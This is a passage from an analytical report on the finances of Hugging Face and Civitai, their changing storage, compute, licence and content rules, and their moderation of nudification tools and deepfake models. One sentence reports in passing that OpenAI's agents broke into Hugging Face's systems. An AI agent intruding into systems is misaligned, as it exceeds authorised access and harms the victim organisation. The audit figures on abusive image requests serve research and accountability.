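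Even so, the hub seems to have become easier to fund. It grew from 13 million users in February to 18 million in September. Annual revenue per user rose from about $6.20 to $8.30, based on Sacra's figures for the nearest dates.

### The storage bill

Suppose the hub holds 300 petabytes. This is a deliberately high assumption, six times the volume assumed for a foundation's full hub, and it leaves room for private files, old versions and very large datasets. Suppose also that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, or $20 per terabyte. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* compares its own prices with $23 per terabyte at Amazon's S3 service and $15 at Backblaze, so $20 is a fair list price. The sum is then:

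300 million gigabytes × $0.02 × 12 months = $72 million a year

At full price, the bill would be about $72 million, almost half of a $150 million run rate. At a quarter of that price, which a company might approach by negotiating hard or running its own disks, the bill would fall to $18 million.

Hugging Face's prices suggest that the true cost is towards the lower end. It charges its largest customers $8 per terabyte a month for public storage, including downloads. At that rate, 300 petabytes would cost $28.8 million a year, and the company presumably does not plan to lose money on its largest contracts.

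Deduplication also reduces storage costs. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, cuts each file into chunks and stores only the chunks it does not already have. If forty people upload identical copies of a 50-gigabyte model, the hub stores 50 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. If a laboratory then retrains the model and changes only 5% of the file, the hub stores another 2.5 gigabytes. Hugging Face advertises a fourfold saving on uploads. If the whole catalogue shrank that much, the $72 million bill would fall to $18 million at list price, or $4.5 million at a quarter of that price.

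The fourfold saving applies to files saved repeatedly, such as training checkpoints. Deduplication almost certainly saves less across the whole catalogue, because further training often changes nearly every weight slightly, which leaves few identical chunks, and a quantised version is mostly new data. Who gains from the saving depends on the contract. Enterprise customers pay for the deduplicated size, according to Hugging Face's (2026) announcement of its Buckets service. Others appear to pay for the full size, in which case the company keeps the difference.

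Hugging Face also limits its costs by rationing storage. It asks users to upload only what others will find valuable, and since February 2026 it has sold extra public storage to paying subscribers, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

### The download bill

Storing a popular model costs almost nothing compared with sending it out. At $20 per terabyte, a 50-gigabyte model costs $1 a month to keep. Now suppose that people download it in full 100,000 times a month. That is 5 petabytes of traffic. Edge, which sells a rival storage service, says that retrieving a terabyte from Amazon's S3 costs about $90, and at that price the hub would pay:

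5,000 terabytes × $90 = $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year

Buyers at this scale pay less than the list price. At $5 per terabyte, the rate assumed for a foundation, the same traffic costs $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, and each download costs 25 cents instead of $4.50. One PRO subscription would cover 36 downloads at the negotiated price, compared with two at the list price.

A cost calculator on Hugging Face gives a hint of what the company pays. In its example, a customer stores 250 terabytes for three years and downloads 100 terabytes a month. On S3, the customer would pay $199,800 for storage and $280,476 for downloads. Hugging Face charges $126,000 for storage and nothing for downloads. If storage costs the company $5 per terabyte a month, it spends $45,000 of the fee on storage and has $81,000 left to deliver 3,600 terabytes. Hugging Face would lose money on this customer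 if delivery cost it more than $22.50 per terabyte, a quarter of Edge's figure.

Deduplication doesn't reduce traffic when someone downloads a model for the first time, but it can when they download an update. If 30% of the 100,000 downloads came from people who already had the previous version, and only 5% of the file had changed, traffic would fall by more than a quarter, cutting the yearly bill at $5 per terabyte from $300,000 to about $215,000. For its Buckets service, Hugging Face can also copy files in advance to the cloud region where a customer's machines run, so a company that starts 200 machines doesn't download the same file from a distant region 200 times.

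### Whether the income covers the costs

On a rough budget, Hugging Face may fall $23 million short of covering its free hub and staff. If two-thirds of the $150 million comes from compute, on which the company keeps 30% after paying for the machines, and it keeps 90% of the rest, it has $75 million for those costs. The foundation estimate was $30 million for delivery and $50 million for 250 employees. Adding the lower storage bill of $18 million brings the total to $98 million.

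With the higher storage bill of $72 million, the shortfall would be $77 million a year. At that rate, the $235 million raised in 2023 would have run out in about three years, and sooner if revenue was as low for most of that time as Sacra estimates. Boudier and Delangue both say that much or all of the money was still there in 2026, which fits the lower bill much better.

The split and the margins are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If Hugging Face kept 53% of its compute revenue instead of 30%, the shortfall would disappear. The budget also omits the chips provided free for demos, which would make the shortfall larger. Still, costs like these make Delangue's claim that the company was close to profitability believable.

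Growth alone would not close the gap. If the hub grew from 18 million users to Delangue's target of 100 million, and costs and income rose in proportion, a $23 million shortfall would become $128 million. To break even, the hub would need a larger share of users to pay, more income from each paying user, or cheaper storage and delivery.

### Advertising and other ways to pay

Boudier said that advertising networks approached Hugging Face a few years ago about HuggingChat, its chat app, and that "we didn't consider at all these proposals". He thought advertising would complicate the trust between users and AI tools. Only about $1.30 of advertising revenue per user per year would close a $23 million gap, so the company may have given up a meaningful amount of money. But the most valuable advertisement on a hub would be a place at the top of the search results, and selling that would compromise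 the neutrality that draws people to the site.

Alibaba pays for ModelScope, which promotes Alibaba's Qwen models and introduces developers to its cloud. ModelScope therefore does not have to cover its own costs, but it depends on one company's plans. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put that hub in much the same position, except that it would promote chips instead of cloud services.

Civitai, an image-model site, sells credits called Buzz at about a thousand to the dollar. Users spend them on generating images and training small models on the site's machines, and can give them to people whose models they like. The heaviest users of computing therefore pay for it, which is a sensible way to fund a hobby. This would work less well for the Swahili laboratory, whose users may run its model once on their own computers and never buy anything. Selling credits also makes Civitai depend on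 thousands of small card payments, and so on the firms that process them.

Hugging Face takes card payments through Stripe, which Nolan reports recently bought OpenRouter for more than $7 billion. OpenRouter competes with Hugging Face's free routing service.

Inference providers can give a model away because they sell the computing that runs it. Storing a 50-gigabyte file costs $12 a year at list price, while renting one Nvidia A100 chip to run it costs $21,900 a year at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour. A provider can only afford to keep a model running if enough customers use it, so this approach pays for a few hundred popular models, not for 3 million. A hub could cross-subsidise the rest, as Hugging Face does. But at a 30% margin, it would need to sell about $327 million of compute a year to cover the $98 million of costs in the budget above, which is more than twice Hugging Face's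 total revenue.

The budget has been possible partly because publishers give Hugging Face their models for free. Eric Hartford, who makes the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini, "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich." He thinks it is unfortunate that the company never found a way for publishers to earn money. Setting aside a tenth of revenue for them would cost $15 million and leave the hub further from breaking even. An equal split among 3 million models would give each one $5, while a split by downloads would send most of the money to large companies that need it least.

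### Investors and their exit

Venture capital has covered the costs that customers' payments did not. Sacra counts $395 million of investment in Hugging Face since 2016. Venture investors buy shares in young companies, expecting to sell them when another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange (an "exit"). Their funds usually last about ten years, and the investors behind the funds want their money back by then. A hub that only covers its costs can therefore satisfy its users without giving its shareholders the return they expect. To earn them 10% a year on the 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, Hugging Face would have needed yearly profits of $450 million, three times its run rate in August 2026.

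Investors accepted such prices because they expected someone to pay more later. Victor and Efrati reported in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation* that the 2023 round valued the company at more than 100 times its annualised revenue. Sacra's estimates put the ratio even higher and allow a comparison with Nvidia's two offers.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Run rate | Ratio |
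|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Funding round led by Salesforce | $4.5 billion | $30 million | 150 |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia's reported offer to invest | $7 billion | $81 million | 86 |
| September 2026 | Sale to Nvidia | $12.93 billion | $150 million | 86 |

On these figures, Nvidia valued each dollar of revenue the same in 2026 as in 2025, and the higher price reflects the growth in revenue. The match is probably a coincidence, since all the run rates are estimates. But it suggests that the price was consistent with what the company's backers had come to expect, even though it looks odd beside the accounts.

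Hugging Face's investors would do well from the sale to Nvidia. Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia*, which draws on Nvidia's regulatory filing, reports that shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion and that up to $1 billion in shares will go to employees who join Nvidia. The $11.9 billion is 30 times the total that investors put in and about 2.6 times the 2023 valuation, so even those who bought last would more than double their money in just over three years.

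### Whether Hugging Face had to sell

Delangue told Observer in June that the company could "self-fund," but in September he appealed for more resources. These statements are consistent if in June he meant the hub as it stood and in September a hub for 100 million people. A shortfall of $23 million a year would use up the 2023 funding in ten years, and one of $128 million a year would use it up in less than two.

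Hugging Face may be under more immediate financial strain. The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation* reports that the company had recently asked OpenAI for $100 million in help with compute costs, two-thirds of its yearly run rate. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, so the company may have been seeking compensation for the break-in rather than asking because it needed money.

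Most of the other evidence suggests that Hugging Face chose to sell and was not forced to. According to The Next Web, it hired bankers to test the market at $13 billion or more, a price that a company in distress could hardly have asked for. Delangue told reporters that it had received and turned down "quite a lot of offers for acquisitions", and that this summer "the planets aligned". He could probably have raised money without selling the company. The $500 million that Nvidia reportedly offered in 2025 for about 7% of the company would have covered an annual shortfall of $23 million for more than twenty years, or one of $128 million for almost four. Other investors might have offered similar terms in 2026, when revenue was nearly twice as high.

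New investment would not have let the existing shareholders cash out, and it would not have brought in Nvidia's engineers or its access to scarce chips. These are real reasons to sell, even for a company that can pay for its hub.

The purchase price does not pay for any hosting either. According to the filing, almost all of the $13 billion goes to shareholders and staff, although Kerravala wrote that the gaps in the tools around open models were "about to get $13 billion of attention". Any money Nvidia spends on the hub's storage, downloads and free demos will come from later budgets, which it has not yet set.

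## Whether commercial pressure has changed prices, access, licences and content rules

Hubs have changed their terms without a change of owner. Hugging Face reduced what it offers for free between late 2024 and mid-2026, before it agreed to the sale, and Civitai rewrote its content rules in 2025 while card processors were threatening to drop it. These changes are fairly easy to establish from announcements and successive versions of both companies' terms, but their causes are harder to establish because companies have an interest in presenting unpopular changes favourably.

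### Free storage at Hugging Face

On 2 December 2024, Hugging Face users noticed a storage quota on their account pages, and nyuuzyou (2024) started a thread about it. Even paying PRO subscribers appeared to have a limit of one terabyte. Yntec, who makes image models, took 448 of them (7.5 terabytes) offline in protest and wrote that most were not available anywhere else. A Hugging Face employee replied that the page only displayed long-standing limits, and that the company was targeting people who "dump random stuff" on the site. In the forum thread *New disk usage quota for Hugging Face users, from December 2024*, staff added that no hard limits were in place and apologised "for the scare".

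Eight days later Julien Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), announced that public storage was free and, "unless blatant abuse", unlimited. Private storage would cost money above 100 gigabytes, or above a terabyte for subscribers. Yntec then restored the public models.

Abuse and the cost of legitimate use were both problems. One contributor to the December thread had no trouble uploading despite being almost 5,000 times over the limit. If this was the one-terabyte limit, the account held about 5 petabytes. Storing that much would cost about $300,000 a year even at the discounted rate of $5 per terabyte a month, while a PRO subscription brings in $108 a year.

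The promise of unlimited storage did not last, and Hugging Face's documentation has since gone through at least three versions. The first matches the December settlement, the second is undated but came before the company began selling extra public storage in February 2026, and the third dates from June 2026.

| | After the settlement | Before February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public storage, free account | Best effort | Best effort, usually up to 5 TB for "impactful work" | Best effort |
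| Public storage, PRO | Unlimited | Up to 10 TB | Up to 10 TB, then from $12 per TB a month |
| Public storage, Enterprise | Unlimited | 500 TB, plus 1 TB per employee | 200 TB, plus 1 TB per employee |
| Extra private storage, per TB a month | $25 | $25 | $18, or less in bulk |
| Largest single file | 50 GB | 50 GB | 500 GB |

Private storage became cheaper, and the Swahili laboratory could now upload its 60-gigabyte model without splitting it. But subscribers lost their unlimited public storage, and grants became harder to get. The first version let anyone with a large dataset write to the company, describe the project and ask for space. By June 2026 Hugging Face offered grants only for high-impact work "where a paid plan genuinely cannot cover the need".

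Some free users learned of the tighter limits from an error message. In *403 Forbidden*, a master's student posting as abhranil14 reported in 2025 that the site had refused uploads for two weeks as a paper deadline approached, although all the student's models were public. The message asked users to write to the company to have their accounts verified. Staff later posted an update telling people who wanted more space to buy a subscription. Another user complained that private files could no longer be made public and that nobody would explain what the limit was.

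The staff's reply suggests that Hugging Face was no longer just fighting abuse. An abuse check would separate honest students from spammers, but a subscription admits anyone who pays $9 a month. Ten terabytes bought separately would cost $120 a month, so a PRO subscriber who uses the full allowance probably costs the company money. Hugging Face therefore needed a limit because of hosting costs, but it probably chose this one to sell subscriptions.

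### Downloads and free computing

Hugging Face also limits how often programs can contact the hub. According to its *Hub Rate limits*, in September 2025 an anonymous internet address could make 3,000 requests for files in any five minutes, a free account 5,000, a PRO account 12,000 and a large organisation on the top plan at least 100,000. The company said it wanted to protect the platform and keep it available to as many people as possible, and it reserved the right to change the free allowances.

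These limits apply to the number of requests, not the gigabytes downloaded. An ordinary user who downloads a model in twenty files is therefore unlikely to reach them, but a company whose servers all fetch files anonymously from one address might.

Docker Hub, where programmers share ready-to-run software packages called container images, is much stricter. Its owner, Docker, introduced download limits in 2020. An older version of Docker's documentation lists limits of 100 downloads every six hours for anonymous users, 200 every six hours for free accounts and up to 5,000 a day for subscribers. The current rules keep both free allowances and give subscribers unlimited downloads. An anonymous address can therefore download 400 images a day from Docker Hub, while Hugging Face's limits would let it download a twenty-file model about 43,000 times a day.

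Between those two versions, only the terms for paying users improved. Hugging Face could easily do the same, since it already advertises higher limits as a reason to subscribe. It would not have to lower its free limits, because the growing use of automated software would make the same limits more restrictive each year.

Hugging Face made its deepest cut to free computing. In 2020 it launched a service that ran hosted models on its own machines, and its *Rate Limits* at one point allowed every signed-up user 1,000 requests a day and PRO subscribers 20,000. In January 2025 it brought in four outside companies to run models, explaining in *Welcome to Inference Providers on the Hub* (2025) that it wanted to concentrate on storing and distributing models and datasets. It also replaced the daily allowance with a monthly credit, which *Pricing and Rate limits* lists as less than ten cents for free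 users and $2 for subscribers.

In the company's own example, an image request that takes ten seconds on its hardware costs 0.12 cents, so the new allowance of ten cents a month covers 83 requests, down from 30,000. PRO subscribers' allowance fell in the same proportion, from 600,000 requests a month to 1,667. People using small text models lost less, because each request costs less.

Many users learned of the change only when their credit ran out. In the forum thread *API inference limit changed?*, one user reported reaching the monthly limit in four days after months of using the same image model at the same rate. A PRO subscriber used up the $2 credit on about 80 news summaries and estimated that OpenAI would have charged 40 cents. He still found the price reasonable "given HuggingFace is non-profit", but the company is for-profit.

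Hugging Face did not restore the old allowance, but on 11 March 2025 julien-c announced pay-as-you-go billing for some providers. Free users, who at first had to stop when their credit ran out, can now buy more. In April 2026 Hugging Face began selling PRO subscribers extra time on its shared demo chips at $1 for ten minutes.

Hosting cost is a convincing explanation for this cut. A free user who made 1,000 of those image requests every day would have cost Hugging Face about $36 a month, more than three months of a PRO subscription. No outside party seems to have demanded the change. As a side effect, the choice of default provider now matters more, which is relevant to the sale. By July 2025 Hugging Face's own service mostly ran small models on ordinary processors, so most requests for large models now go to outside providers.

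### How card processors changed Civitai

Civitai had faced pressure from suppliers before. In late 2023 OctoML, which supplied computing for its image generator, added a filter against sexually explicit images and then ended the relationship. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that this followed the news site's investigation, which cited internal messages describing some users' images as possible child pornography. Civitai added its own controls that week, including a block on nude images of certain celebrities.

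The payment firms were harder to replace. Civitai (2025) later told its users that the firms had given it an ultimatum in January 2025: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." NSFW ("not safe for work") mostly means sexual content, which was a large part of what people made on the site.

Civitai first made a partial concession in April, when it banned depictions of incest and self-harm, along with fetishes involving bodily excretions or nappies. It also stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* attributed these changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai gave the same cause in a later post about its moderation software, where it had less reason to shift the blame. It wrote that it had needed several new content categories that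 April "to meet the needs of payment processors".

The concession did not satisfy Civitai's processor. On 20 May, Civitai warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it would lose card payments in three days. The processor withdrew a day early, without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's credits, or start and renew memberships by card. Before the deadline, Civitai quickly introduced annual memberships and bulk packs of credits. It promised cryptocurrency payments and American bank transfers within about a week, and expected to accept cards again the following month. When some users asked why it did not drop the April rules, Civitai answered that specialist processors, which accept riskier customers, would not even open discussions unless the rules stayed in place.

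On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) went further and banned all models and images depicting real people, however innocent. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford plays him. Civitai cited the demands of its prospective payment partners and the spread of laws on deepfakes, naming the US Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported the same two causes.

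Pressure from payment firms explains Civitai's ban on models depicting real people far better than the laws do. The Take It Down Act does not cover harmless portraits, and sites had another year to comply with it. Civitai had to finish the removals that same week, a deadline it attributed to its payment partners. It hoped to allow such models again once it could verify the consent of the people they depict.

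Card payments did not return in June. For months Civitai relied on gift cards, cryptocurrency and a peer-to-peer payment service, while the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In August it opened Civitai Green, a view of the site without adult content. On 13 October it turned Green into a separate service with its own credits, which users could buy by card through Stripe.

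The new arrangement also affected people who had never paid. On both sites, users could no longer make adult images with the free credits they earned through activity. Civitai gave the processors' requirements as one reason and said the rule would also deter people from using free credits to probe its safety systems. Users could still spend free credits on training a model, whatever they planned to make with it.

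When Civitai announced the split, it promised that its main site would remain "freedom-first" and that this "won't change", but by late 2026 the main site was the restricted one. According to Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, Civitai moved adult content to a separate address, civitai.red, in April 2026 and accepted only cryptocurrency there. Sogni sells a competing service, so its account of the payment terms is weak evidence, but Civitai's own changelogs support the division between the two sites. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an early November update that lets a model have different titles, descriptions and covers on each site. Software checks the civitai.com version for adult content, and both listings lead to the same files. Payment processors therefore seem to have affected what the main site displays and sells more than what Civitai stores.

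Civitai also mentions paid model versions and usage limits that depend on a member's plan in its November update notes. Both could help replace lost income, but Civitai does not give that reason in the notes, and a company with a normal card processor might have introduced them anyway.

Most of this account comes from Civitai, which has an interest in users blaming a payment company rather than its managers. Independent reports confirm that it announced these changes, but they rely largely on its explanation for them. Still, the sudden loss of card payments is hard to explain otherwise. A competing image-model site, Tensor.Art, also cited payment processors when it "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities in July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

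Civitai also closed to users in the United Kingdom on 24 July, for a different reason. In a notice that a forum user copied in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it attributed the closure to the Online Safety Act. It cited biometric age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said it could not feasibly comply. The Act would still have applied if Civitai had started accepting cards again.

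Users organised on Discord to save the banned models before Civitai deleted them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had uploaded copies of some to Hugging Face. These copies amounted to about a seventh of the models *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted, though others may have been uploaded to sites nobody has checked.

Hugging Face also uses Stripe, so it could face a similar threat. It would be better placed to resist than Civitai was, because companies can pay for a Team subscription through an Amazon account and its largest customers sign annual contracts.

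### Licences

Hubs have much less influence over licences than over storage. The publisher chooses a model's licence, and Hugging Face displays the label the publisher selects. Someone can therefore label a model Apache 2.0 even if they adapted it from one whose licence bans certain uses. The original terms may still apply, and a company that relies on the label could breach them without knowing.

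Relabelling of this kind may be common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced how their traits changed as people adapted them. Licences tended to move from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to keep the same freedoms. The paper calls this drift counter-intuitive. Someone who adapts a model usually has no right to loosen its terms. Some publishers may have obtained permission, but many probably chose a familiar licence without checking. Model cards also became shorter and relied more on templates as models were adapted, which suggests that publishers take less care in writing them.

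A later study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), seems to point the other way. It measured the share of Hugging Face downloads that went to models under each type of licence. Licences that allow open use lost share, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden purposes.

Both findings can be true, because one compares models with their adapted versions and the other counts downloads. Suppose a company releases a model with an acceptable-use policy, and 100 hobbyists publish adapted versions under Apache 2.0. Every adaptation has a looser licence than the original, but if the original gets 10 million downloads and each adaptation gets 1,000, then about 99% of downloads are of the restricted model. Real adaptations are far more popular than that. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of downloads to models further trained on examples of the desired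 answers, so mistaken licence labels could affect many users.

The shift in downloads is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company may add an acceptable-use policy to prevent harm, limit its legal risk or protect its reputation, and downloads can also shift because one restricted model becomes popular. The terms of individual developers are clearer evidence.

Stability AI had let people use earlier versions of its Stable Diffusion image models commercially for free. In June 2024, wanting income, it released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that required commercial users to pay. Civitai temporarily banned models based on it because the terms were unclear. The next month, partly because the people and sites that had made its models popular objected, Stability allowed free commercial use by anyone with less than $1 million in yearly revenue.

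Meta narrowed its terms over regulation. In September 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, it excluded people and companies based in the European Union from using the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family. It kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. Other large developers were loosening their terms at the time, and DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the very permissive MIT licence. Competition from such models gives Western developers a reason to be more generous, so commercial pressure can also make licences more open.

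Hugging Face also tried a more restrictive licence in July 2023, when it put text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, under custom terms to stop larger companies from hosting a copy of its paid service. Chaumond admitted in a statement reproduced by Willison that the experiment had failed. The licence had brought in no extra business by itself and had discouraged outside contributors, who could not be sure what the unusual terms allowed. Hugging Face went back to a standard licence.

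Publishers choose whether to gate their models, just as they choose the licences, so users who request access to Llama on Hugging Face are waiting for Meta's approval. Hubs can still build licence terms into their own services. Since October 2026, Civitai's adult site has marked some base models "SFW only" in its image generator because their licences forbid adult content.

### Sorting the causes

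The table lists the main changes and their likeliest causes. "None known" means that there is no evidence of a reversal.

| Change | Date | Stated reason | Reversal | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face restricts the licence of its own software | July 2023 | Larger companies could copy its paid service | Full | Competition |
| Meta excludes EU users from some Llama models | September 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | None known | Law |
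| Hugging Face displays storage quotas | December 2024 | Abuse | Public storage, after eight days | Hosting cost |
| Hugging Face replaces free requests with small credits | Early 2025 | A new focus on storage and distribution | None, but users can buy more | Hosting cost |
| Civitai bans some fetishes | April 2025 | Payment firms and wider scrutiny | None known | Payment firms |
| Civitai bans likenesses of real people | May 2025 | Payment firms and new laws | None known | Payment firms |
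| Civitai closes to UK users | July 2025 | Online Safety Act | None known | Law |
| Hugging Face caps subscribers' public storage | By early 2026 | Space should go to useful work | None, but subscribers can buy more | Hosting cost and sales |
| Civitai moves adult content off its main site | By November 2026 | Card payments, when it first split the service | None known | Payment firms |

No change in the table can be traced to a hub's owner. Hugging Face's cuts began almost two years before the Nvidia deal. Investors may have wanted the company to spend less or earn more, but there is no public evidence that they asked for any of these changes. The record is therefore not evidence for or against the fear that Nvidia would favour its own products. It does show that an independent hub can withdraw free services, so independence alone does not protect users from higher prices.

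The payment cases are the clearest evidence that an outside company can change a hub's content rules. Civitai resisted for months while looking for a processor that would accept its site unchanged, but in October it concluded that even high-risk processors would not. Hugging Face, by contrast, could abandon its quota plan within eight days because the decision was its own. Contributors also had some power over Hugging Face, since they could remove models that made the site worth visiting. They protested less visibly when the company later tightened its terms in small steps.

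It is harder to tell whether hosting costs or the wish to sell subscriptions explains the storage cap, because the cap serves both purposes. The sale could help to distinguish them, because Nvidia could easily afford to restore unlimited public storage for PRO subscribers. If the hub's costs were the only obstacle, the cap should disappear or rise sharply. If Nvidia keeps the cap and continues to charge $12 a terabyte, the cap is more likely a way to sell storage.

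## Whether hubs enforce the safety rules they publish

Civitai deleted its models of real people when payment firms threatened its income. Hugging Face has faced no such public ultimatum, so its record shows how a hub behaves when enforcement is largely its own choice. The company discloses little about its moderation, so outsiders must piece that record together from audits and news investigations.

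### The written rules and the report button

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023 and made consent its central value. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) applies consent to what users see and to how other people represent them. The company also said it preferred to let users and uploaders settle disputes, "intervening only when necessary".

The *Hugging Face Content Policy* in force in August 2026, as archived by ConductAtlas, lets the company remove files, block access to them, and suspend or close accounts. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company and then take the case to an independent dispute body under EU law.

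Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. According to its *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, dataset or Space by choosing a reason and writing a description, after which the site opens a public discussion. This works well for a broken file or a licence dispute, but badly for a woman who finds a model made to imitate her, because her complaint would draw attention to it. She can email the company instead.

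Hugging Face staff do act on private reports. In the notice *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee no-mad told a Space's owner that a private report had led staff to forbidden material in its gallery. Staff had flagged the Space and would reinstate it once the owner removed the material or added guardrails. In a similar notice, no-mad told another owner that whoever provides a Space is responsible for keeping its use lawful. For high-risk models, Hugging Face also considers milder steps, such as making a model less visible, gating it or asking the owner to make it private. These steps give a careless owner a chance to fix a problem, but they are unlikely to work on someone who built a tool for a banned purpose.

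Hugging Face does not appear to publish how many reports it receives, how many items it removes or how many moderators it employs. Under EU law, it should already have published some of these figures. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), online services must publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. These reports cover complaints, the typical time taken to act on them and removals made on the company's own initiative. Only the largest platforms must disclose how many moderators they have. Hugging Face suggested improvements to the file format in its *2024 DSA Response* (2024), so it knew about the requirement, but no such report from the company is easy to find.

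### The July 2026 audit

The AI Forensics report *Unmoderated by Design* provides the most detailed outside evidence. On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative tool. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produce images or video for any check on inputs or outputs. This covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3%, or about 15, checked the output before showing it, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of the 15 used a free filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, so a basic check takes a developer little effort.

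GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and the audit left out private and gated Spaces. It also measured only the safeguards that a Space's author had written. A Space with no filter could still be safe if its model refused harmful requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models too, and seven of nine undressed the person pictured. They took the nine from the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranks highest by default, and gave each model an AI-generated picture and one plain request, without trying to trick it. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan. Nine is a small sample, but these models power the tools that Hugging Face shows visitors first.

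To find out what people ask for, the researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each prompt and always returned an error message. In one week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 1,081 |
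| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all | 39 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Few requests involved celebrities, although the researchers could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people.

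The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces as adult tools. That makes sense in comparison with Spaces that are marketed that way, but the error messages may have raised the figure. Someone who wanted to remove a background would probably have left after one failure, while someone making a sexual request might have reworded it several times. If everyone who made a sexual request tried three times and everyone else tried once, about 47% of users would have made such requests, which is still very high for an ordinary image editor. The Spaces also received more than seven requests a day that targeted minors, without any promotion.

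### The company's reply

Hugging Face told WIRED that some developers of image-editing tools had left a "gap" in their use of safeguards, and that it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. Both statements appear in Hassan's letter. The second claim is plausible if it means reading everything users type, since each Space runs its author's code and may handle text and pictures differently.

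A hub can test what a Space does without watching its users. On 5 August 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that runs such tests automatically. They used it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that could produce intimate images of people without their consent.

Testing the 500 most popular Spaces would cost only about $170, assuming ten minutes each on a $2-an-hour chip, as in the earlier estimate for screening models. If seven in nine failed and staff spent 15 minutes on each failure, the review would take one person about two and a half weeks. Running the same test on all 1.5 million Spaces would cost about $500,000 before staff time, though most Spaces do not edit images and would not need it.

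Hassan asked the company how many Spaces it had identified and removed, and what it had done to test filters. She wanted answers by 20 August, but neither she nor the company appears to have published a reply. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). Brandstätter's *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026) reports that the Commission said it was examining them.

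### What happens after a complaint

When Transformer found the celebrity pornography models in July 2025, it sent Hugging Face the links. One of the models imitated a teenage-looking actress. Hugging Face removed only some of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Transformer soon found many more such models from those users. Brigitte Tousignant, a spokesperson, said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself or relied on others to report them.

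Transformer returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, which describes one user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of public figures. The targets included sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge, and the file names made the tools' purpose clear. Most of the uploaders from the 2025 investigation still appeared to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. The company did not respond before publication.

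A complaint can get a file removed without prompting the hub to check the uploader's other files. It can also lead to uneven treatment. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company left up very similar models of Joe Biden when it took down the Xi ones. If the rule against impersonation had driven the decision, the company should have removed both sets.

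Hugging Face was also quicker to remove reported phishing pages, which imitate real login screens to steal passwords, than to find them itself. The security firm Aikido found 42 of them on Spaces on 16 October 2026 and told Hugging Face the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that every page was offline or no longer public by 29 October. But 23 of the 42 had been online for more than a year. Aikido had no visitor data, so the number of victims is unknown. Most of the pages showed signs of having been built with DeepSite, Hugging Face's own website builder, so the company had an obvious place to look for them.

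### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models of identifiable people by analysing the models' names, descriptions and tags. That method worked on Civitai in early 2025, when uploaders usually wanted others to find their models, but it would work much less well today.

After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 of them. The Oxford researchers had counted almost 35,000 across both sites. The difference may come partly from later uploads and partly from models their method missed.

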